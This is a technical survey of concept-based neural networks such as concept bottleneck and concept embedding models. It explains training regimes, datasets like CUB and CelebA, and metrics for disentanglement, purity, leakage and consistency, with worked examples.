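# Disentangled and consistent concept representations: how the two aims conflict in concept-based models

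## How concept-based models represent a concept

A concept-based model is a neural network that describes its input in human terms before it produces an answer. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has a black head, whether its wings have stripes and so on, and then predicts the species from those estimates. In this literature, a concept is a property that people have named and labelled in the training data, usually one that is either present or absent. This design is useful in practice because a birdwatcher who notices that the network has the head colour wrong can correct that one estimate and see whether the predicted species changes.

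Systems of this kind for recognizing faces and animals existed by 2009, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and most later work starts from their version.

### Two stages

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) applies two functions in sequence. The concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept predictions, $\hat c = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ maps those predictions to a label, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because $\hat y$ depends on $x$ only through $\hat c$. Training requires examples with both concept labels $c$ and a class label $y$, but the trained model takes only $x$ as input.

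Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network into a concept-based model by resizing one layer to exactly $k$ neurons and adding a loss term that aligns each neuron with its own concept. They did this for bird images and for knee x-rays, where the model uses ten graded signs, such as bone spurs, to grade the severity of arthritis.

### The datasets

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without bird expertise marked 312 attributes on the photographs, and two workers might label the same belly differently, one as red and the other as rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have. The vote removes noise, but it also makes the concept labels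 depend only on the species, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even when its wings are out of view.

TravelingBirds is CUB with changed backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. They paired each species with one type of scene in the training set and reshuffled the pairings in the test set. Their CBMs misclassified 48 to 50 per cent of the test birds, compared with 63 per cent for a network without concepts. They attribute the gap to several species sharing each concept, which meant the CBMs had seen each concept against several backgrounds. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train on ordinary CUB and change the backgrounds only after training.

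CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with 40 binary attributes. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the eight attributes that split the faces most evenly, defines a class for each combination of them ($2^8 = 256$ classes), and gives the models labels for only six of the eight. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes for each face, so the concept list is incomplete. Cai and colleagues use this version alongside a complete one, in which the six labelled attributes alone define 64 classes.

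*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, labelled for 85 attributes. All images of a class share the same concept labels, as in CUB, and *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lists this as a limitation of the dataset.

### Three ways to train

Independent training fits the two stages separately, each on the true concept labels:

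$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y).$$

Here $L_C$ measures the error on the concepts and $L_Y$ the error on the label. Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, then fits the label predictor on the encoder's actual output, with $L_Y(f(\hat g(x)), y)$ as its loss. Joint training fits both stages at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x), c\big) \Big].$$

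In joint training, the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the task loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept supervision, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training becomes sequential training.

Independent training keeps the label predictor closest to the human meaning of the concepts. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that this predictor learns from true concept values and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training removes this mismatch and still prevents the label loss from changing the encoder. Joint training lets the label loss change the concepts.

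On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured label errors of 24.0 per cent for independent training, 24.3 for sequential and 19.9 for joint, against 17.5 for the same network without concept supervision. Removing the mismatch through sequential training therefore did not reduce the error, while letting the label loss update the encoder in joint training reduced it by about four points. The average concept error stayed near 3 per cent in all three regimes, so concept accuracy does not show what changed inside the encoder to produce the gain.

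### From one number to a vector

A network can pass the concept "black head" to its label predictor as a logit, a probability or a hard value. Suppose the encoder's raw score for the concept, its logit, is 2. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns this into a probability of 0.88, and a threshold at 0.5 turns the probability into a hard value of 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) accordingly distinguishes between hard CBMs (with independent training), soft CBMs and logit CBMs (both with joint training).

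The choice matters because a real number can hold more information than the single bit of a hard value. A jointly trained network could score "black head" at 0.88 for one black-headed species and 0.97 for another, and its label predictor could learn to tell them apart by that difference. Researchers call this leakage. The choice also affects accuracy. When Koh and colleagues fed probabilities instead of logits to the label predictor of their joint model, the error on CUB rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. They suspect that squashing the logits with a sigmoid makes optimisation harder.

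A richer form is a vector, usually called a concept embedding. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes all these forms in one scheme, where a concept is a function from inputs to $[0,1]$. To compute it, a probe $\pi$ extracts a representation of the concept, which may have many dimensions, and an activation function $\sigma$ reduces that representation to a single number for how present the concept is. In a soft CBM, the representation and the number are the same. With a concept embedding, a person reads the number, while the label predictor receives the whole vector, including any information the number leaves out.

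### Concept embedding models

The best-known model of this kind, the concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, was designed to handle incomplete concept lists. If the labelled concepts omit something the class depends on, a bottleneck that represents each concept as a single number tends to lose accuracy. One earlier fix, the hybrid CBM, widens the bottleneck with extra neurons that have no concept label. This recovers accuracy, but the prediction hardly changes when a person corrects a concept. A CEM instead adds the extra capacity to each concept's representation.

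1. A backbone network turns the input $x$ into a code $h$ for the whole image.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers compute two vectors from $h$: a "present" vector $\hat c_i^+ = a(W_i^+ h + b_i^+)$ and an "absent" vector $\hat c_i^- = a(W_i^- h + b_i^-)$. The function $a$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones.
3. A scoring layer, the same for all concepts, reads both vectors and returns the probability that the concept is present, $p_i = \sigma(W_s[\hat c_i^+, \hat c_i^-] + b_s)$.
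4. The model mixes the two vectors in that proportion: $\hat c_i = p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,\hat c_i^-$.
5. It joins the $k$ mixed vectors end to end and passes them to the label predictor, typically a single linear layer.

The model is trained jointly to minimize a weighted sum of label loss and concept loss. In the experiments on birds and faces, each vector has 16 entries.

An invented example with two entries shows what the mixture does. Take the concept "black head", a code $h$ that also has two entries, zero biases in step 2, and the weights

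$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^- = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 3 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A black-headed bird over water produces the code $h = (1, 0)$. The present vector is $(2, 1)$ and the absent vector is $(0, 3)$. If the scoring layer weights these four numbers by $1, 1, -0.5, -0.5$ and adds $-0.1$, the sum is 1.4 and the score $p$ is about 0.8. The mixture is then $0.8 \times (2,1) + 0.2 \times (0,3) = (1.6,\ 1.4)$.

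A second black-headed bird, of another species and in a forest, produces $h = (0, 1)$. The present vector is now $(1, 2)$ and the absent vector is $(0.5, 2.5)$. The scoring layer again gives 0.8, but the mixture is $(0.9,\ 2.1)$. A person reading the scores sees the same value for both heads, while a label predictor that subtracts the second entry of the mixture from the first gets $0.2$ for the first bird and $-1.2$ for the second.

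The difference arises because both vectors are functions of $h$, and $h$ encodes the entire picture, including the background, the species and every other body part. Nothing in the architecture restricts the "black head" vectors to information about the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this effect in trained models, where the vectors for "has white wings" formed two clear clusters, one for present and one for absent, and vectors for birds of the same species lay close together within each cluster. They counted this as a strength because it suggests that the vectors capture more than the label.

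Their accuracy figures, averaged over five training runs, support the original motive. They used CUB, the incomplete CelebA task, and Dot, a synthetic yes-or-no problem. In Dot, two binary concepts record the rough directions of two hidden arrows, and the label depends on the angle between the arrows.

| Label accuracy (%) | CUB | CelebA, 6 of 8 attributes | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with hard values | 67.1 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
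| CBM with probabilities | 73.0 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| Hybrid CBM | 70.7 | 30.2 | 96.7 |
| CEM | 77.1 | 30.6 | 97.1 |
| Same capacity, no concept supervision | 73.4 | 26.8 | 97.6 |

On Dot, the scalar models do no better than chance, while the CEM is nearly perfect. On CelebA, the CEM's lead over the hybrid model is well within the variation between runs, so the case for preferring the CEM rests mostly on how the two models respond to correction. Parisini and colleagues are more critical of the CEM's design, which they see as favouring accuracy over interpretability.

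### Interventions

Intervening on a concept means replacing its predicted value with the correct one at test time and letting the label prediction update. In a CBM that uses probabilities, a prediction of 0.3 becomes 1 if the concept is present. A logit has no natural "true" value, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. In a CEM, the person overwrites the score $p$. If the model gave "black head" a score of 0.1 and an expert sees that the head is black, the expert sets $p$ to 1, and the label predictor receives $\hat c^+$ instead of $0.1\,\hat c^+ + 0.9\,\hat c^-$. For the two birds in the example, the resulting vectors are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The intervention determines which of the two vectors the label predictor receives, but the values in that vector still come from the image.

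Interventions act on the model, not on the world, so changing a bird's head color in the model can change the predicted species but not the bird's actual species. One use of interventions is to correct the model's mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, stresses a second use, which is to give the model hints. For example, a radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can tell the model before it processes the x-ray. Interventions also test whether a model really predicts from its concepts, since such a model should become more accurate as people correct more of them.

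Experiments usually use the dataset's own labels in place of an expert's corrections. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with very little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when given the true values. On CUB, researchers correct related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour corrects every wing-colour entry.

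CEMs are trained with random interventions, a procedure Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call RandInt. At each training step, and separately for each concept, the model replaces its score $p_i$ with the true value $c_i$ with probability 0.25. When this happens for a concept that is present, the mixture consists of the present vector alone, so the label loss can adjust only that vector, while the concept loss still adjusts both. CEMs trained without RandInt gained less from interventions at test time. RandInt helped ordinary CBMs slightly on CUB and hurt them on the incomplete CelebA task.

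They also tested deliberately wrong interventions. A CEM lost little accuracy after a few of these, while CBMs that use hard values or probabilities lost more. They suggest this is because even the wrong vector carries information about the class.

### What designers ask of the representation

Designers want three things from these vectors. First, the representation of "black head" should be separate from those of other concepts, so that it carries information about the head and not about the back, which "black back" covers. This should hold even though, as Cai and colleagues note, the two concepts usually occur together in birds. Second, the representation should mean the same thing in every image, regardless of species or background. Third, all the representations together should carry enough information for the model to predict the label correctly.

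## What it means for concept representations to be disentangled

Designers who want the representation of "black head" to be separate from those of other concepts usually call this goal disentanglement. The word comes from disentanglement learning, a neighbouring field that tries to recover the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size or colour, often without labels. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, argue that concepts are factors of this kind, as people perceive them. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) note in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* that the word had no single meaning even in its original field. In work on concept-based models, a representation may be called disentangled for having any of at least four properties, without necessarily having the others: vectors at right angles, statistical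 independence, freedom from background and other irrelevant information, and purity.

An invented flock of 100 birds shows the difference. Forty have both a black head and a black back, 40 have neither, 10 have only the black head and 10 have only the black back. A model labels both concepts correctly for every bird, outputting exactly 1 or 0 for each concept. No concept predictor could be more accurate, so this model is a useful test case for each definition.

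### Orthogonality

Two vectors are orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them is zero:

$$\cos(v_{\text{head}}, v_{\text{back}}) = \frac{v_{\text{head}} \cdot v_{\text{back}}}{\lVert v_{\text{head}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{back}}\rVert} \approx 0.$$

The vectors may be concept embeddings or directions inside an ordinary network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses directions. It takes the dot product of an image's activations with a concept's direction as the image's score for that concept, then measures how well the scores separate images with and without the concept. If "black head" lies along $(1, 0)$ and "black back" along $(0, 1)$, moving an image's activations along the head direction does not change its score for "black back".

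The angle between two concepts' directions does not depend on how often the concepts occur together. If black heads and black backs always occurred together, all birds would sit at $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. The directions would still be at right angles, but you could infer either concept from the other. The perfect model always passes the orthogonality test because it has one neuron per concept, and the axes of two neurons are always orthogonal. In a more realistic example, the synthetic birds in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, 70 per cent of the birds with a given beak type share one particular tail type. Adjusting the concept vectors can change the angle between them but not this percentage.

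### Independence

Independence is a statistical property, and researchers express it through mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually counted in bits:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The representation of "black head" is independent of "black back" if $I(\hat c_{\text{head}}; c_{\text{back}}) = 0$. In the flock, half of the birds have a black back, so the uncertainty about back colour is one bit. Among black-headed birds the share is 80 per cent, and among the rest it is 20 per cent, so knowing the head colour leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between head colour and back colour is therefore 0.28 bits.

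The perfect model fails this test because its head score equals the true label and so carries the same 0.28 bits. It could pass only if some heads' scores were wrong, so independence begins to conflict with a constant meaning. Real datasets have the same problem. Concept labels in CUB, for example, are highly correlated. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that existing definitions and metrics often assume independent factors, and they propose an information-theoretic definition that remains valid without that assumption.

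Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors, so researchers often use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) instead. It compares two sets of similarities:

1. For $n$ images, compute a matrix $K$ that records how similar the head representations of each pair of images are. The usual measure is a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
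2. Compute a matrix $L$ in the same way from the back representations.
3. Centre both with $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, which subtracts the averages. Here $I$ is the identity matrix.
4. Combine them: $\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \dfrac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is large when birds with similar head vectors also tend to have similar back vectors. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) treats it as a continuous scale, where values nearer zero mean weaker dependence. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains that, with a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero if and only if the two variables are independent.

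The choice of kernel affects which kinds of dependence can be detected. Suppose three equally common kinds of black-headed bird get head logits of 1, 2 and 3, and only the kind with logit 2 has a black back. The correlation between logit and back colour is zero, even though the logit determines the colour. A linear kernel misses this dependence because it detects only linear relationships, whereas the kernels that *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) calls characteristic can detect any dependence given enough data.

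An estimate from a finite sample also has a bias of order $1/n$, according to *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019), so a small positive value is weak evidence of dependence. A permutation test accounts for this bias by shuffling the back representations among the images many times, which breaks any link between the two lists. If the original value exceeds nearly all the values from the shuffles, the representations are dependent.

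### Separation from nuisance

A nuisance is anything in the picture that the concepts do not describe, such as the background. Cai and colleagues use "disentanglement" mainly in this sense, for separating a concept from irrelevant features of the image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures the failure to do so as

$$I(N; \hat c \mid c),$$

the information that the representations $\hat c$ hold about a nuisance $N$ once the true concepts $c$ are known. Perfect separation means a value of zero.

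The condition on $c$ is necessary because a true label can give information about the background. If black-headed birds spend more time over water, knowing that a head is black makes water more likely, and no model should be faulted for that. The test is whether the representation reveals anything more about the background among birds with identical concept labels. Concept embeddings of $(1.6, 1.4)$ for a black-headed bird over water and $(0.9, 2.1)$ for one in a forest can fail this test, even if the two birds share every labelled concept. The perfect model passes because its output for a black head is 1 against any background.

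Ordinary training does little to produce this separation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the concept loss rewards a model for including information about the concepts but does not penalise it for including anything else. The label loss also encourages the model to keep any nuisance factor that helps predict the class.

### Purity

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, wanted a criterion that would work for correlated concepts. They call a representation pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as its own true label does. In terms of information, an impure representation exceeds the limit

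$$I(\hat c_i; c_j) \le I(c_i; c_j) \quad \text{for } j \neq i.$$

In the flock, the true head label carries 0.28 bits of information about the back colour, so a pure head score may carry up to 0.28 bits. The perfect model meets this limit. Suppose a leaky model scores "black head" at 0.97 when the head and back are both black, 0.88 when only the head is black, and 0.03 when the head is not black. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels every head correctly. But its head score also reveals the back colour of every black-headed bird, and it carries 0.64 bits about the back, more than twice the limit.

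The perfect model therefore lacks only one of the four properties, independence. Training for independence on correlated concepts conflicts with accurate prediction, but training for purity does not.

### Scores for disentanglement and purity

The DCI disentanglement score comes from a framework that Eastwood and Williams published in 2018. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use it in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They train a model such as a random forest to predict every true concept from all the learned ones, and record a relevance $R_{ij}$ for how predictive learned concept $i$ is of true concept $j$. With $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_\ell R_{i\ell}$, the score for learned concept $i$ is

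$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij},$$

and the model's score is a weighted average over concepts. If the head score is relevant only to the head, $D_i$ is 1. If 10 per cent of its relevance goes to the back, $D_i$ falls to 0.53, and with an even split it is 0. Debole and colleagues define disentanglement differently from what this score captures: changing one concept in the input should not affect the predictions of the others. The DCI score involves no such change, only patterns of prediction across existing images.

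Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the oracle impurity score (OIS) to measure purity directly. For each pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict the true concept $j$ from the learned representation of concept $i$. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random bird with the concept above a random bird without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These values fill a $k \times k$ matrix $\pi(\hat c, c)$. A second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, holds the AUCs for predictions from the true labels. The score is the distance between the two:

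$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (Debole and colleagues print the formula without the square root, so their version does not have the same upper limit of 1.)

In the flock, the true head label predicts the back with an AUC of 0.8. The perfect model matches this and has an OIS of 0. The leaky head score can reach 0.92, and if the back score is pure, the OIS is 0.12. The OIS includes deviations in both directions, so it also rises when the head score predicts the back too poorly. A head score with no information about the back would have an AUC of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and this gap would count as impurity. A representation can therefore have a worse OIS because it has become more independent.

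The niche impurity score (NIS) covers information spread across several representations. For a true concept such as "black head", its niche consists of the learned concepts whose absolute correlation with it exceeds a threshold $\beta$. A classifier then predicts "black head" using only the learned concepts outside the niche. The NIS averages the resulting AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1:

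$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

Here $\mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)$ is the AUC for concept $i$ at threshold $\beta$. A value of 0.5 means that the concepts outside the niche reveal nothing.

Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract what the true labels would predict. The correlation between head and back in the flock is 0.6, so for every threshold above 0.6 the back score falls outside the head's niche. A classifier that makes full use of the back score reaches an AUC of 0.8, which gives the perfect model an NIS of 0.62 instead of 0.5.

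Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the scores on representations they built by hand. They drew 3,000 samples of five mildly correlated binary concepts. In the pure version, each present concept received a random value between 0.95 and 1, and each absent one a random value between 0 and 0.05. For the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching slice, so any single value is enough to recover all five concepts.

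The OIS rose from 4.7 per cent for the pure version to 22.6 per cent for the impure one, and the NIS rose from 66.3 to 72.4 per cent. The DCI score fell only from 99.99 to 99.50 per cent, and three other disentanglement metrics showed no significant difference. The DCI score probably changed so little because a random forest can predict each concept from its own score with a single threshold, without using the information hidden in the other scores.

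Even the OIS measured only part of the impurity. Given the correlations in this experiment, a network that fully decoded the slices would have raised the OIS to about 75 per cent. The OIS therefore depends on how well its small networks learn, as well as on what the representation contains.

The same researchers also tested for nuisance information. They trained a CBM on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, after giving 75 per cent of the images a background colour tied to their class. On clean test images, this model predicted the concepts about as accurately as a CBM trained without the colours, but it predicted the labels poorly. Its OIS and NIS were also higher. They conclude that its concept scores encoded the background colour. This evidence is indirect because OIS and NIS measure information about other concepts, not about the background.

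### Leakage

Purity concerns only the other concepts, but a representation can also carry extra information about the label. Parisini and colleagues bring both under one definition of leakage, which compares what the learned concepts reveal with what the true concepts reveal. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) covers the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CTL}_i.$$

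$H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, its total uncertainty in bits. If there are four equally common species and two have black heads, identifying the species takes two bits. The true head label supplies one bit, or 0.5 after dividing by $H(y)$. A head score that also distinguishes the two black-headed species supplies 1.5 bits, or 0.75, so its CTL is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) covers pairs of concepts. It scales each mutual information by the entropies of the two quantities, $\tilde I(a,b) = I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, and compares the learned pair with the true pair:

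$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ \tilde I(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - \tilde I(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

For each concept, Parisini and colleagues average $\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}$ over the other $k-1$ concepts, then average the results over all $k$ concepts. The perfect model has an ICL of 0, since both terms equal 0.28. When the head score is leaky and the back score is pure, $\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}$ is 0.27. Unlike the OIS, this score takes the maximum with zero, because they treat learned concepts that reveal less than the true ones as a sign of poor concept learning, not leakage.

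Parisini and colleagues are a better source for the interconcept formula than Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which repeats an index in its definition, $I(\hat C_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i)$. No model could satisfy this inequality, because nothing carries more information about a concept than the concept's own label. The accompanying figure makes clear that the second concept should be $C_j$, which gives $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. The corrected inequality still differs slightly from the ICL, which compares two learned concepts with each other.

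In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure of label leakage, $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, which is the information about the label that the learned concepts add once all the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and learned concepts, then comparing their errors. In synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimate followed the true level in nearly all settings, although it was sometimes negative, which the true value cannot be.

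The two measures can disagree. Suppose a head score leaks only the back colour, and back colour helps to identify the species. The CTL is positive because the head score predicts the species better than the true head label does. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero because the concept list already includes the back. A single leak between concepts can raise both the CTL and the ICL, so the two scores do not measure separate amounts of leakage.

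### Which scores predict behaviour under intervention

Leakage matters in practice because a label predictor that relies on it may get worse when a person corrects the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found this on dSprites, where they trained one CBM with probabilities and another with logits to fairly similar accuracy. Random interventions improved the probability model's label accuracy but sharply reduced the logit model's. The logit model also had considerably higher OIS and NIS values, which suggested that these scores could be used to detect when interventions are unsafe.

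Parisini and colleagues tested that idea more widely, with an intervention score

$$S_{\text{int}} = y_{\text{acc}} - y^{*}_{\text{acc}}.$$

Here $y^{*}_{\text{acc}}$ is the model's label accuracy after a person has corrected every concept, and $y_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts. A high $S_{\text{int}}$ means that the model's label predictor learned to depend on something other than the true concept values.

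They first compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered objects, two CBMs both predicted concepts and labels perfectly, but their $S_{\text{int}}$ scores were 0 and 0.67. The CTL and ICL clearly separated the models in every pair, while the OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to do so. The NIS tended to be lower for the models with more leakage.

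They then evaluated hard CBMs, whose independent training and hard values rule out leakage as they define it. The CTL and ICL correctly stayed close to zero. The OIS was clearly above zero on every dataset, comparable to its values for models with substantial leakage, and the NIS was high throughout.

Finally, they trained CBMs with probabilities or logits at many values of the concept weight $\lambda$, and correlated each leakage score with $S_{\text{int}}$. A correlation of 1 would mean the score tracks the damage from interventions perfectly. TabularToy is a small synthetic dataset with three concepts, and HAM10K is a dataset of skin lesion images with 18 concepts.

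| Correlation with $S_{\text{int}}$ | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
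| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that their scores systematically outperform the OIS across all datasets. This is true of the CTL, whose correlation is higher than that of the OIS and statistically significant in all eight rows. The ICL is more comparable to the OIS, since both measure information about other concepts. It does slightly worse than the OIS in three rows but clearly better on TabularToy and on the two real datasets, CUB and HAM10K. Much of the improvement therefore comes from measuring information about the label, which the OIS was not designed to capture.

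This validation applies to models that represent each concept as a single number. CEMs can perform well under intervention even when leakage is severe, so $S_{\text{int}}$ is not a useful benchmark for them. The CTL and ICL formulas are also hard to apply to CEMs. Estimates of mutual information change with the number of dimensions, so subtracting the value for a one-bit label from the value for a 16-entry vector would be misleading. For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues report the mutual information without subtracting the true labels' share. These values can rank CEMs trained on the same dataset with vectors of the same size, but a high value may partly reflect concepts that really do occur together.

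## What it means for a concept to keep its meaning across inputs

Consistency is the requirement that a concept's representation means the same thing in every image. Formally, given the value of concept $i$, its representation $\hat c_i$ must be statistically independent of the context $Z_i$:

$$I(\hat c_i; Z_i \mid c_i) = 0.$$

A concept's context is everything in the image other than that concept's value, including the other concepts, the background and the species. Among black-headed birds, the "black head" vector should therefore contain no information about the back colour, the species or whether the bird is over water. The same should hold among birds without black heads.

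Consistency implies purity, because a head vector that depends on the back colour only through the head colour cannot carry more information about the back than the head colour does. Purity does not imply consistency, since a pure vector may still vary with the background. The perfect model of the 100-bird flock is consistent, but the CEM in the earlier example is not, since it gave the two black-headed birds different vectors, $(1.6, 1.4)$ and $(0.9, 2.1)$.

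The definition is demanding for a deterministic network such as a trained CEM. If such a network produces different vectors for two black-headed birds, the difference must come from something else in the images. Exact consistency allows only two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which carry at most one bit of information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a model that moves towards this state by adding a component that predicts each representation from the concept's value alone.

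### Accuracy, noise and repeated training

Koh and colleagues define concept accuracy as how accurately the encoder predicts each concept, averaged over concepts. It measures only whether the predictions are correct, so a score can be 100 per cent accurate and still inconsistent, as the leaky head score from the flock is (0.97 with a black back, 0.88 without one). A network that outputs the same vector for every image, whatever the colour of the head, is perfectly consistent but useless, so consistency is only worth having together with accuracy.

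A model can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that CUB's concept labels depend only on the species, so a network could reach 100 per cent concept accuracy by recognizing the species and looking up its attributes. They compared these labels with crowdworkers' annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs, and on about 84 per cent when the annotators were most certain. A model that reported only what is visible would agree with the standard labels about as often. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, so such a model could probably do better than 82 per cent, but it could not identify attributes of parts that are out of view. Trained CBMs reach about 97 per cent, and Saralajew and colleagues infer that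 the difference comes from cues to the species.

Stability under noise concerns random changes to the pixels. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) blends each input $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, giving $(1-\theta)x + \theta\epsilon$, and raises $\theta$ step by step to see how models respond to interventions. Under light noise, a head score could stay at 0.97 for one species and 0.88 for another, which would make it stable but inconsistent. Heavy noise can hide the head altogether, and a consistent model may then choose the wrong vector even though its two vectors have not changed.

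Agreement between training runs compares models, whereas consistency across inputs is a property of a single model. One run may represent a black head as $(1,0)$ and its absence as $(0,1)$, while another reverses the two. Both models are consistent, because each label predictor has learned the code of its own encoder. Ten runs could also agree closely and still be inconsistent, if the vector varies with the background in all of them.

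*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept consistency" in yet another sense. Its score measures how similar in meaning the images that most strongly activate a concept are to one another. This is useful for concepts that a network discovers without labels, but it does not test whether the concept's representation stays the same in the remaining images.

### Variance and cosine similarity

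The most direct measure is the variance of a concept's embedding around its mean, which Cai and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat c_i - \bar c_i \rVert_2^2\big], \qquad \bar c_i = \mathbb{E}[\hat c_i].$$

For the two black-headed birds, the mean is $(1.25, 1.75)$ and the variance is 0.245. The average should cover only images with the same concept value, because otherwise the variance includes the gap between "present" and "absent", which the model needs. The measure also depends on scale. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the label predictor's weights by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the variance 100 times larger.

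Cosine similarity removes the problem of scale, but it can make important differences look small. The two birds' vectors have a seemingly high cosine of 0.90, even though the label predictor in the earlier example gave them very different outputs. It also ignores length. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ have a cosine of 1, but a label predictor that adds the entries outputs 2 for the first and 6 for the second.

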